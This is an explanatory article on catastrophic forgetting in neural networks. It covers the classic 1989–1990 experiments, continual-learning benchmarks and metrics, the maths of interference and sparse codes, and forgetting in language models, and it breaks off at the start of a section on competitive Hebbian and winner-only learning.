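# Catastrophic forgetting in continual learning, and how competitive Hebbian learning and gating limit it

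## Learning tasks in sequence and measuring what is lost

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is the sharp loss of previously learned abilities when an artificial neural network trains on something new. It is a main obstacle to continual learning, in which a network learns from data whose distribution changes over time, without retraining on everything from the start. Psychologists first documented the effect around 1990 in networks of a few dozen units, and it persists in modern deep networks. Remedies include competitive Hebbian learning, which changes only the units that best match the current input, and gating, which switches on only part of the network for a given task or input.

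Catastrophic forgetting reduces accuracy and also makes networks expensive to update. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes the usual industrial workaround. Engineers periodically retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data together, because training on the new data alone would ruin what the network could already do.

### Why shuffled data hides the problem

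A neural network passes an input through layers of simple units. The connections between units carry weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. Training compares the network's output with the correct answer and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

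$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, η for the step size (the learning rate) and L for the loss on the current batch. The rule has no term for examples outside the batch, so a step that lowers the loss on the batch can raise it on other examples.

Forgetting hardly matters in ordinary training, because programmers shuffle the data. If a network is learning to read handwritten digits, almost every batch contains a few of each digit, so a step that makes the network worse at reading threes is corrected when more threes appear. If the data is sorted instead, with all the zeros and ones before the twos and threes, the corrections for zeros and ones stop halfway through, but later steps keep changing the weights used to recognize them. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both tasks when their examples alternate,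 so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the forgetting.

### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

People who built such networks in the 1980s, then known as connectionists, expected some interference, but not much. Hinton and colleagues had suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks.

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) tested this with school arithmetic. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, describe the network as having 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, with every unit connected to all units in the next layer. Each digit of a sum had its own 12 input units and was represented by turning on three neighbouring ones. The code for 2 was the code for 1 shifted by one place, so the two codes shared two active units. The remaining four inputs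 marked the operation, such as plus or times.

The network first learned the 17 "ones" facts, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it made no errors. It then trained on the 17 "twos" facts alone. After one run through the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57%, and after a second run it was 30%. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of this research, reports that accuracy continued to fall, to 20% within five trials, 1% after five more, and 0% by the fifteenth. Two sums, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, belonged to both lists, but performance declined even on these in the first trials of the new training.

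A second experiment allowed a comparison with people. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood taught volunteers to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for instance) and then to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. Memory for the first list faded gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network an equivalent pair of lists, with an extra input pattern to mark which list applied. After the same amount of training on the second list, people retained about half of the first list, while the network retained almost none of it. The network's forgetting was called "catastrophic" because of this contrast with human memory. Changing the number of hidden units or the learning rate, training longer on the first list and freezing some of the weights all failed to solve the problem.

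Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same problem in networks that model recognition memory, the ability to tell whether one has met an item before. Ratcliff used encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input at their output. A close reproduction counts as recognition, and a poor one marks the item as new. Ratcliff trained the networks on items one after another, as volunteers study them in a memory experiment, and then tested them. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. With more learning, their ability to tell studied items from unstudied ones also either declined or fluctuated, whereas people generally improve. The arithmetic experiment could not have exposed this second failure. Ratcliff tried networks of several sizes and types, so the result did not depend on one design.

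Hetherington and Seidenberg doubted that the arithmetic result meant as much as McCloskey and Cohen thought. They rebuilt the network and removed the shared sums, which left 16 problems in each set. The network still forgot. Of the 16 ones problems, it got 8.6 right on average after one pass through the twos, and 2.8 after five. But when they retrained it on the ones together with a new set of threes, it relearned the ones much faster than it learned the threes. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five. Psychologists call this faster relearning "savings". The weights evidently still held something useful about the ones, even when the network's answers were wrong.

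Hetherington and Seidenberg then introduced new problems gradually while phasing out old ones, over five stages of ten passes each. Thirty-five passes after the last ones problem, a span of 2,730 trials on other sums, the network still answered 11.8 of 13 ones problems correctly. They concluded that training in strict blocks had largely caused the forgetting, and that no child learns arithmetic that way.

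This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a model of childhood learning. As a solution to forgetting, however, the gradual timetable requires storing old problems, because it works by presenting them again. French therefore classes it as a rehearsal method. He adds that later experiments found forgetting that quick relearning did not reverse. Hetherington and Seidenberg accepted that Ratcliff's case was harder to dismiss, because a recognition experiment does present unrelated items in strict order and at a pace that leaves little chance to rehearse.

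### The stability-plasticity dilemma

Stephen Grossberg, who builds mathematical models of the brain, had already been writing about this tension since the early 1980s, calling it the "stability-plasticity dilemma". The phrase heads a section of *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory* (Grossberg, 1984). In *Brain Learning, Attention, and Consciousness*, he defines it as the problem of how a brain learns quickly and stably without catastrophically forgetting what it has already learned. In *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, Carpenter and Grossberg (1986) describe the dilemma in engineering terms, saying that a recognition system must be plastic enough to learn about significant new events, yet stay stable despite irrelevant or often repeated ones.

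Retaining old tasks and learning new ones are each easy alone. A network with a learning rate of zero forgets nothing but also learns nothing, while one with a high learning rate fits the latest task at the expense of earlier ones. Evaluating a remedy for forgetting therefore requires measuring both how much the network retains and how much it can still learn. Many methods that reduce forgetting do so partly by making the network less able to learn new tasks.

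### Three test settings and two benchmarks

Most experiments on continual learning split a standard dataset into tasks and present them one after another. (Streams without clear task boundaries also exist, and matter for agents that learn as they act.) The most common dataset is MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. *CL3*, a paper on a lifelong-learning method, describes it as 70,000 greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A modern network trained on all ten digits shuffled together makes almost no mistakes.

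Split MNIST divides the digits into five pairs: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. The network trains on one pair at a time and never goes back. At the end comes a test on all five pairs, and here experimenters have a choice that changes the difficulty enormously. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, set out three settings because the lack of a common framework had made published methods hard to compare. The settings differ in whether the network receives a task label at test time, meaning a signal that tells it which task an input belongs to, and, if it does not, whether it has to work the task out. Take a test image of a 7:

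| Setting | Task label at test time | Question for the network | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Given ("this is from the 6-and-7 pair") | Is it a 6 or a 7? | 50% |
| Domain-incremental | Not given, and not needed | Is it even or odd? | 50% |
| Class-incremental | Not given, and must be inferred | Which of the ten digits is it? | 10% |

In the task-incremental setting, a network can have a separate set of output units, or "head", for each pair, and the task label selects the head. Training five separate networks, one per pair, would avoid forgetting entirely, so preventing forgetting is easy in this setting, as van de Ven and colleagues observe. A method should therefore be judged by whether it improves on the five separate networks, either by using less memory or by letting one task help another. The same test applies to gating methods that rely on a known task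 label.

The domain-incremental version keeps the same two outputs throughout. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* labels the first digit of every pair 0 and the second 1. The network isn't told which pair it is seeing, but it can answer "odd" without working out whether the digit is a 7 or a 9. Learning to drive in sunshine and then in snow has the same structure, because the job stays the same while the inputs change.

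Class-incremental learning is much harder. The network must end up as a ten-way classifier, yet, as *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* stresses, it observes only two classes at a time. At no point in training does it have a 1 and a 7 side by side to tell apart. The task breaks into two parts, finding the right pair and then choosing within it:

$$P(\text{7} \mid x) = P(\text{pair 6–7} \mid x) \times P(\text{7} \mid x, \text{pair 6–7})$$

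Suppose a network shown a 7 gives a probability of 0.60 to the correct pair, 6 and 7, and 0.99 to the 7 within that pair. The product is about 0.59, and nearly all the doubt is about which pair the image belongs to. A network that has drifted to answering 8 or 9 for every image can score no more than about 20%, even if it could still tell a 6 from a 7 when given the pair. A Split MNIST score therefore means very little unless it is reported with whether the network was given the pair during testing.

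Permuted MNIST creates each task by drawing one random reordering of the 784 pixel positions and applying it to every image. The first task may use the original images, but from the second on, they look like static to a person. The labels remain the ten digits. A network in which every input connects to every unit of the next layer has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so a scrambled version is exactly as hard for it to learn as the original. A fall in accuracy on the first task therefore cannot be due to the later tasks being harder. Experimenters usually run this benchmark in the domain-incremental setting, with the same ten outputs for every permutation and no task label, though they can also supply the label. The benchmark resembles few real problems, because real changes rarely destroy an image's layout while leaving its content intact.

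### Average accuracy and backward transfer

To measure forgetting, an experimenter tests the network on every task after each stage of training and writes the results in a table, the matrix R. The entry $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task j just after training on task i. Here is a sequence of three tasks, with invented numbers:

| | Tested on task 1 | Tested on task 2 | Tested on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
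| After training on task 1 | 0.95 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | |
| After training on task 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The diagonal shows how well the network did on each task when it had just learned it. The bottom row shows what remains at the end. Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, where T is the number of tasks:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j} = \frac{0.60 + 0.75 + 0.96}{3} = 0.77$$

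Backward transfer is the mean change on the earlier tasks between the moment the network learned each one and the end of the sequence. The last task drops out of the sum, since nothing came after it:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right) = \frac{(0.60-0.95) + (0.75-0.94)}{2} = -0.27$$

The network lost an average of 27 percentage points on each of the first two tasks. A positive value would mean that later training had improved performance on earlier tasks, which rarely happens in deep networks.

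Neither average accuracy nor backward transfer is enough by itself. Van de Ven and colleagues describe two networks trained on two tasks in sequence. The first ends with 0% accuracy on task 1 and 100% on task 2, and the second ends with the reverse, so both average 50%. If the first network had mastered task 1 before losing it, its backward transfer is −1. The second network's backward transfer is 0, which indicates no forgetting, because it never learned task 2 and so kept its performance on task 1.

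The mean of the diagonal, sometimes called learning accuracy, exposes the rigid network. It also ties the other two numbers together:

$$\text{ACC} = \text{learning accuracy} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}$$

In the three-task example, the diagonal averages 0.95, and 0.95 − (2/3) × 0.27 gives 0.77 again. A method can raise average accuracy by forgetting less or by learning each task better initially, and the equation separates these two effects. It does not measure the resources a method uses, such as stored examples, extra units or added computation. R is based only on the answers a network gives without any relearning, so it does not show savings of the kind Hetherington and Seidenberg found.

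### The main families of remedy

Replay, or rehearsal, mixes old examples into the new training data, so the loss covers both old and new examples. The old examples may come from a store or from a second model trained to generate them. In 1995 Robins showed that even random inputs can help if one records the network's outputs for them before the new training, then trains on those pairs alongside the new data.

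Weight protection leaves the old data out and penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In its common form the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i s_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight i after the previous task and $s_i$ its estimated importance. Moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the loss if its importance is 10, and only 0.0005 if its importance is 0.1. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates importance from the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the network's outputs are to a small change in each weight. Synaptic intelligence (SI) instead keeps a running estimate during training, which usually takes less computation.

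Growing the network means adding units for each new task and leaving the old ones unchanged. This protects old abilities by construction, but the network gets larger with every task.

Sparse competition lets only a few units respond to each input, so different inputs tend to use and change different weights. French tried an early version in which an extra training step strengthened the most active hidden units and weakened the rest. This reduced forgetting substantially, as long as the network did not have to learn too many patterns.

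Gating multiplies each unit's activity by a factor, often 0 or 1, so that a different sub-network is active for each task or input. In the task-incremental setting, the task label can determine the gates. Without a label, the system has to compute them from the input or its context, and a wrong choice can send an old input through weights that were not trained on it.

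## How new learning overwrites old

Gradient descent corrects a network's answer to a new item by changing weights that old items also use. The damage to the network's answer for an old item depends on the size of the network's error on the new item and on how much activity the two items share.

### The interference term

Suppose one output unit reads a layer of hidden units. Each item produces a list of hidden activities, h, and the output is y = w · h, meaning that each activity is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. The network already answers correctly on an old item, A. It now takes one training step on a new item, B, whose target is $t_B$. With the squared-error loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y_B - t_B)^2$, the gradient is the error multiplied by B's activities, so the step is

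$$\Delta w = -\eta\,(y_B - t_B)\,h_B$$

The output for A is $w \cdot h_A$, so the same step changes it by

$$\Delta y_A = -\eta\,(y_B - t_B)\,(h_A \cdot h_B)$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two items. The formula doesn't include A's target, so the step moves A's output by the same amount whether that output was right or wrong.

Suppose a network has three hidden units, with $h_A = (1,1,0)$ for item A and $h_B = (0,1,1)$ for item B, so the items share only the middle unit. The weights start at (0.5, 0.5, 0), the targets are 1 for A and 0 for B, and the learning rate η is 0.5.

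| | Weights | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on B | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| After one step on B | (0.5, 0.25, −0.25) | 0.75 | 0 |
| After one step back on A | (0.625, 0.375, −0.25) | 1 | 0.125 |
| After another step on B | (0.625, 0.3125, −0.3125) | 0.9375 | 0 |

The first step fits B exactly but changes A's output from 1 to 0.75. If A had activated only the first unit, its output would have stayed the same, because the step does not change the first weight. If training keeps alternating, as in the last two rows, each return to an item repairs most of the damage, and the weights settle near (0.67, 0.33, −0.33), which fits both items.

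The same term produces generalisation. If the network had never trained on A, and A's correct answer were also 0, the move from 1 to 0.75 would be an improvement. Overlap spreads each correction to other items, which helps if they need a similar correction and otherwise harms them.

In a network with hidden layers, training also changes the weights that produce $h_A$, so A's activities can drift. The principle still holds approximately, because a nearly silent unit passes on little signal and the weights leaving it barely change. Winner-only updates and gates use this by keeping most units out of each training step.

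### Activation overlap and sharpening

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, argued that forgetting is a direct consequence of overlap, and he developed the argument in a journal article the following year. He measured what he called activation overlap by taking the smaller of each hidden unit's activities for two items and averaging over the units. For example, activities of (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) give an overlap of (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3, most of it from the third unit. If every unit is either fully on or fully off, activation overlap is the dot product divided by the number of units. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, a 2021 study of forgetting measures, notes that experimenters can compute overlap at any step, even within a single task, whereas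 a retention test requires a second task.

A look-up table stores each item separately and has no overlap, so new entries never disturb old ones, but it has no answer for an item it does not contain. A network that spreads every item over all its units generalises well and forgets badly. French wanted something in between, which he called semi-distributed representations, and proposed "activation sharpening" to produce them. At each presentation, the algorithm picks the k most active hidden units and adjusts activities by a sharpening factor α:

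$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{old}} + \alpha(1 - A_{\text{old}}) \quad \text{for the } k \text{ most active units}$$

$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{old}} - \alpha A_{\text{old}} \quad \text{for the rest}$$

With α = 0.2 and k = 1, activities of (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) become (0.68, 0.40, 0.32). The algorithm treats the difference between the old and sharpened activities as an error and uses backpropagation to adjust the weights from the input to the hidden layer. It then performs an ordinary training step. Over many presentations, each item comes to rely on a few strongly active units.

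French trained a network with 8 input, 8 hidden and 8 output units on 11 associations, then taught it a twelfth. When he tested one of the original 11, the first answer was almost always badly wrong, so he counted the training cycles the network needed to relearn it, stopping at 500. The averages over 20 runs were:

| Hidden units sharpened | 0 (standard) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
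| Cycles to relearn | 330 | 81 | 53 | 175 | 326 | 346 |

Sharpening therefore left more of the old association in the weights, even though the network still failed the first test. Sharpening two units worked best, which fits French's suggested rule of thumb of sharpening the fewest units that give every pattern a distinct code. With eight units, sharpening one at a time allows only 8 codes, too few for 12 associations, while sharpening two allows 28.

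The shortage of codes became serious on a larger dataset. In *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations*, French (1994) trained a network with 10 hidden units to predict the party of 50 members of the US Congress from their votes. He then taught it 10 invented "mavericks", who voted with one party on six key issues but belonged to the other. The network forgot the original 50 completely, and relearning them took significantly longer with sparse codes than with standard training. Average overlap was low only because most units were inactive for both parties. The few active units were largely the same for both, so changing their weights disrupted everything the network had learned, and no other active units could compensate.

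French concluded that items with different answers need activity patterns that are both well separated and spread over many units, and that low average overlap is not enough. His replacement method, context biasing, compares each item's hidden activities with the previous item's and pushes them apart, more strongly when the two targets differ more. On the voting data, this cut relearning time by more than half.

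Researchers also disagreed about how much sharpening harms generalisation. French reports in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a workshop summary, that Stephan Lewandowsky found no loss of generalisation from methods like sharpening. Lewandowsky did find a loss when a method narrowed the range of inputs to which fixed hidden units respond. French replied in 1994 that Lewandowsky had compared overall levels of output activity, which stay much the same while the output patterns change and lose detail.

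Too much generalisation can also destroy a memory. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* describes what Sharkey and Sharkey called "catastrophic remembering". After learning enough patterns, an encoder network like Ratcliff's may copy any input to its output, so every new item looks familiar.

### Why sparse codes share so little

French's voting network had only 10 hidden units. In a larger layer, sparse codes can be both numerous and well separated. Suppose each item switches on a random set of k units out of n. Any unit active for the first item has a chance of k/n of being active for the second, and there are k such units, so the expected number in common is

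$$k \times \frac{k}{n} = \frac{k^2}{n}$$

With k = 50 active units out of n = 1,000, two items share 2.5 units on average, and about 7% of pairs share none. With 500 active units, the average would be 250. Using only 50 active units still allows about $10^{85}$ different codes.

The interference formula gives the resulting amount of forgetting. Suppose k of a layer's n units are active for each input, each with an activity of 1. A learning rate of 1/k then corrects the output for B in one step, and changes the output for A by an average of k/n times that correction. In a layer of 1,000 units, this is 5% with 50 active units and 50% with 500. Enlarging the layer does not reduce forgetting if the number of active units grows in proportion, because k/n stays the same.

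These figures apply to unrelated items and random codes, but a trained network gives similar inputs similar codes, which it must do to generalise. Small effects can also accumulate if they push the same way. If a hundred new items each move A by 1% in random directions, the movements mostly cancel, but in the same direction they add up. According to *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, a 2017 comparison of methods, sparsity can also make new tasks harder to learn.

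### Similar tasks, different tasks and those in between

The most similar tasks do not interfere most, because the formula multiplies overlap by error. When the second task is identical to the first, overlap is at its maximum, but the network already answers correctly, so the error is almost zero. Tasks that activate entirely different units have no overlap, so they do not interfere even if the error is large. As a crude illustration, let overlap equal a similarity s between 0 and 1, and let error equal 1 − s. Their product, s(1 − s), is zero when s is 0 or 1 and largest when s is 0.5.

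Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found this pattern in deep image classifiers. To locate the forgetting, they split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into two tasks of five classes each. Freezing the layers nearest the input during the second task barely affected how well the network learned it. When they restored the layers nearest the output to their earlier values after training on both tasks, accuracy on the first task rose considerably. Most of the forgetting was therefore in the later layers, which justified a simplified model in which only the final layer changes. That model yields the interference formula summed over all the new examples.

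Ramasesh and colleagues found two effects of task similarity that at first seemed to conflict. A network trained to tell two animals apart forgot less when the next task used two other animals than when it used two objects, such as a ship and a truck. But when the first task included two animals and two objects together, the network forgot more about the classes most like the new task. They explain that training only on animals doesn't teach a network to represent objects differently, so both kinds of second task overlap heavily with the first. Learning animals and objects together forces the network to separate them, which protects its representations of one group when those of the other change.

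In one experiment, researchers varied the similarity between two tasks by blending the images and labels of a dissimilar second task with those of the first. The network forgot most at intermediate blends. In another, they trained a network on six broad categories, then changed only the species in two of them, medium and small mammals. For example, possums and raccoons replaced foxes and porcupines. Among the four unchanged categories, the network forgot large carnivores more than vehicles, food containers or electrical devices.

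Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, traced the same pattern to individual units. They used a "teacher-student" setup, in which a fixed random network (the teacher) supplies the correct answers and another network (the student) learns to reproduce them. Each of two teachers had one hidden unit, and the student had two, plus a separate output head for each teacher. It therefore had room to learn both tasks perfectly. During the first task, one student unit matched the first teacher and the other stayed almost idle. What happened next depended on V, the overlap between the two teachers' weights:

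- With V = 1, the student kept using its trained unit, which already suited the second task.
- With V = 0, it recruited the idle unit and left the trained one nearly unchanged.
- At intermediate values it did some of each, pulling the trained unit away from the first task, and forgot most.

The student always had a spare unit, so the forgetting came from how gradient descent used the network rather than from a shortage of units. Lee and colleagues found a similar trade-off on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They silenced one hidden unit at a time, measured how much the error rose, and found that only one or two units mattered greatly for the first task. The more the second task resembled the first, the more it relied on the same units.

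Tasks can be similar in their features, the hidden activities they need, or in their readout, the way the output combines those features, a distinction made in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021). For example, sorting digits by whether they are odd and then by whether they are above 4 can use the same features with different readouts. *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* (Hiratani, 2024) analysed a linear teacher-student model and found that similar features with dissimilar readouts are catastrophic, while dissimilar features with similar readouts are relatively benign. French's mavericks are an example of the catastrophic combination because they voted like one party but were labelled as the other.

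Forgetting does not always peak at intermediate task similarity. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, an October 2026 study of online continual learning, four other tasks separated the first task from the last, and forgetting rose steadily with the number of classes those two did not share. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) found no statistically significant independent effect of similarity, and suggested that its effect depends on how complex the tasks are. A single similarity score therefore cannot reliably predict forgetting.

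### Strong and weak features

In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026), Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues tested whether overlap itself predicts what a network loses. They studied superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Real data rarely comes with a list of its features, so they built artificial data from known ones. A fixed random network turned combinations of 50 features into signals of 2,000 numbers, and an encoder compressed these into a much smaller layer, with only 9 units in one version and 5 in another. Each task used a different set of features, and training included replay.

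At intervals they fed the encoder each feature alone and recorded the resulting hidden activities, $w_i$. The length of $w_i$ measured how strongly the network represented the feature. Overlap was the sum of the squares of the other features' activities along the same direction:

$$S_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(w_j \cdot \frac{w_i}{\lVert w_i \rVert}\right)^2$$

They then fitted an equation relating changes in a feature's strength to its current strength, its overlap with other features and the time since it first appeared. Weak, heavily overlapped features lost strength most steeply. Strong features were much more stable, even when they shared their directions with many others. Overlap generally grew over training but dipped briefly whenever a new task began.

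Inputs with fewer active features led to more overlap in this experiment. This doesn't contradict the k²/n calculation, which concerns sparse activity in a large hidden layer, because Wasilewski and colleagues made the inputs sparse and forced them through a narrow layer. When features rarely occur together, a network can represent them in shared directions with little added error.

The result complicates French's account but does not overturn it, because overlap still did harm where features were weak. It was also obtained with replay already limiting the damage, and it concerns the strength of features rather than accuracy. The main pattern was consistent between runs, although the fitted coefficients varied.

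### Words that the new data never uses

A network can also damage its answers for items that never appear in the new data. Language models choose each next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary, and each token has its own list of output weights, called its output embedding. The model takes the dot product of each embedding with the current hidden activities, and a function called softmax converts the results into probabilities. For token t, with probability $p_t$, the gradient is

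$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - \mathbf{1}[t = y])\,h$$

where $\mathbf{1}[t = y]$ is 1 if t is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. This is again an error multiplied by hidden activity. A token that never occurs in the new text is always a wrong answer, so every step pushes its probability down. The same thing happens to the outputs for 0 to 7 when a ten-way digit classifier trains only on 8s and 9s.

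These pushes are tiny for a rare token, but Adam, the optimiser that most language models use, enlarges them. It divides the recent average gradient by the sum of a measure of the gradient's usual size and a small constant, ε. If the gradient is consistently $10^{-7}$ and ε has its default value of $10^{-8}$, the step is 91% of full size. With ε at $10^{-4}$, the step is about 0.1% of full size.

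In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained existing language models on 40 million tokens of Korean without replay. They froze one group of parameters at a time and measured how much this reduced forgetting, which they tracked as worsening predictions on English and code. In five models of 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest typical gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing an equal number of parameters in the body of the network removed 0.4% to 12%. A sixth, smaller model collapsed at its normal learning rate, and freezing helped only after they lowered the rate.

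Where in the model forgetting occurred depended on the new training data. For one 410-million-parameter model, 34% of the tokens in the old test material occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the new training text when that text was mathematics, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean. Forgetting, measured as the average rise in loss per token, was 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. When two models trained on English instructions instead, freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of the forgetting.

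Raising ε for the output embeddings alone reduced forgetting by 39% to 68% in seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. The exception was the small model that collapsed. Editing the embeddings after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, so the change has to be made during training.

### Forgetting that reverses itself

Researchers call it "spurious forgetting" when a network retains knowledge but fails to express it, as in the savings that Hetherington and Seidenberg found. In one form, old answers return even though training continues on new material alone.

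Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, produced forgetting in a transformer, the type of network used in language models. They trained it on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, until it could recall every fact, and then trained it only on biographies of new people. When the new biographies overlapped with both old sets, recall of A and B declined slowly. When they overlapped only with B, recall of A collapsed before the network had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined.

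To explain the sequence, Palit and colleagues built a small memory network in which each fact links a key (the person) to an answer. All keys share a common part, and a number α sets how large it is, so any two keys have an overlap of about α. The answers to A come from one half of the vocabulary, and the answers to B and the new facts come from the other. Training on the new facts then moves the hidden activities of every old fact by approximately

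$$\dot{h}_A = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The cancellation that Hinton and colleagues expected does not happen here, because all the new answers lie in the same half of the vocabulary and the errors push in a common direction. When Palit and colleagues drew the new answers from the whole vocabulary, the common push largely cancelled, leaving only gradual forgetting.

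The common shift makes the network favour the wrong half of the vocabulary for A, but it leaves the differences between A's facts mostly intact. Even when performance on A was lowest, most of these facts still had the correct answer ranked first within its own half. Recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales hidden activities to a fixed overall size, so a large common shift shrinks the part of the activity that distinguishes one fact from another. This helps at first, while the network's specific guesses about the new facts are wrong. Once the network has learned those facts, the shift hinders its answers, so further training on them reverses the shift and performance on A recovers. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause lasting loss.

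Interventions supported this account. In the small network, removing the part of the weight change that acted on the common direction restored A almost entirely. Subtracting the shift eliminated the collapse in the transformer trained on biographies, and removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained language model. But the lasting erosion remains a problem, and the recovery requires certain conditions, including that the new answers be concentrated in one part of the vocabulary.

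### The stability gap

Replay can also leave a temporary loss of performance, which researchers call the stability gap. Rijksuniversiteit Groningen's *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026) explains that even if a network keeps practising an old task, its performance on that task falls when a new one begins, then recovers. Experimenters noticed the drop when they tested networks during training instead of only at the end.

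The three-unit example shows one way this can happen. We can restart from the original weights and train on A and B together at every step, with a smaller learning rate of 0.1. At the first step the error on A is zero, so only B's error changes the weights. Training on A can correct A's output only after that output has changed.

| Steps of joint training | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
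| Output for A (target 1) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Output for B (target 0) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The dip may have further causes in deep networks, but in the example it requires only shared units and an old task that starts with no error. Average accuracy and backward transfer miss the dip because they use tests run after each task ends. Detecting it requires testing old tasks repeatedly during the first steps after a switch to a new task.

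## Competitive Hebbian learning and how it confines change to a few units

Competitive Hebbian learning changes only a few units at a time and does not use the output error that drives gradient descent. In its simplest form, it finds the unit whose weights are closest to the input, moves those weights closer to the input, and leaves the other units unchanged.

### From Hebb's product to Oja's rule

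In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to activate another, the connection between them strengthens. The simplest formula multiplies the two activities:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,x\,y$$

Here x is the activity of the sending unit, y is the activity of the receiving unit, and η is the learning rate. The rule is local, meaning that the change to each connection depends only on the activity of the two units it joins. Backpropagation also uses the error at the network's output.

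Parisi, Kemker and colleagues (2019) explain in *Continual lifelong learning with neural networks* that a Hebbian rule based only on the product of input and output activity is unstable. A larger weight makes the receiving unit more active, which makes the next increase larger. For a single connection with y = wx, an input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each presentation multiplies the weight by 1.1, so after 50 presentations it is about 117 times its original size. Modellers can prevent this growth by capping the weights or the average activity.

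In 1982 the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja built the limit into the rule itself:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,y\,(x - y\,w)$$

The subtracted part grows with the square of the unit's activity, so it eventually cancels the Hebbian increase. In the one-connection example, the weight stops changing when it reaches 1. A unit with many inputs settles on weights whose squares sum to 1. If the inputs average zero, these weights point in the direction along which the inputs vary most, called the first principal component.

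Oja's rule prevents runaway growth but not forgetting. Suppose an old task has left a unit with weights (1, 0), and a new task presents the input (0.6, 0.8) again and again. The unit's activity is 0.6, so with η = 0.5 the first step adds

$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times \big[(0.6, 0.8) - 0.6\,(1, 0)\big] = (0, 0.24)$$

The weights keep turning until they reach (0.6, 0.8), which erases the old direction. If each unit in a layer applied the rule separately, all of them would learn the same direction and lose it together.

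Units therefore need a way to divide the inputs among themselves. For example, each unit can learn only what the layer as a whole has not yet captured, if yw in Oja's formula is replaced with the sum of that product over all the units. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, trained networks this way on features from video and sound. Their networks' codes retained less irrelevant detail than those of comparable sparse networks trained by backpropagation, but accuracy was slightly lower on some datasets. They did not test forgetting, and their rule still changes every active unit.

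### Updating only the winner

Winner-only learning gives each input to a single unit. Each unit j has a weight vector $m_j$, called its prototype, with as many numbers as the input. The winner is the unit whose prototype is closest to the input, and it alone changes:

$$\Delta m = \alpha\,(x - m) \quad \text{for the winner}, \qquad \Delta m = 0 \quad \text{for all other units}$$

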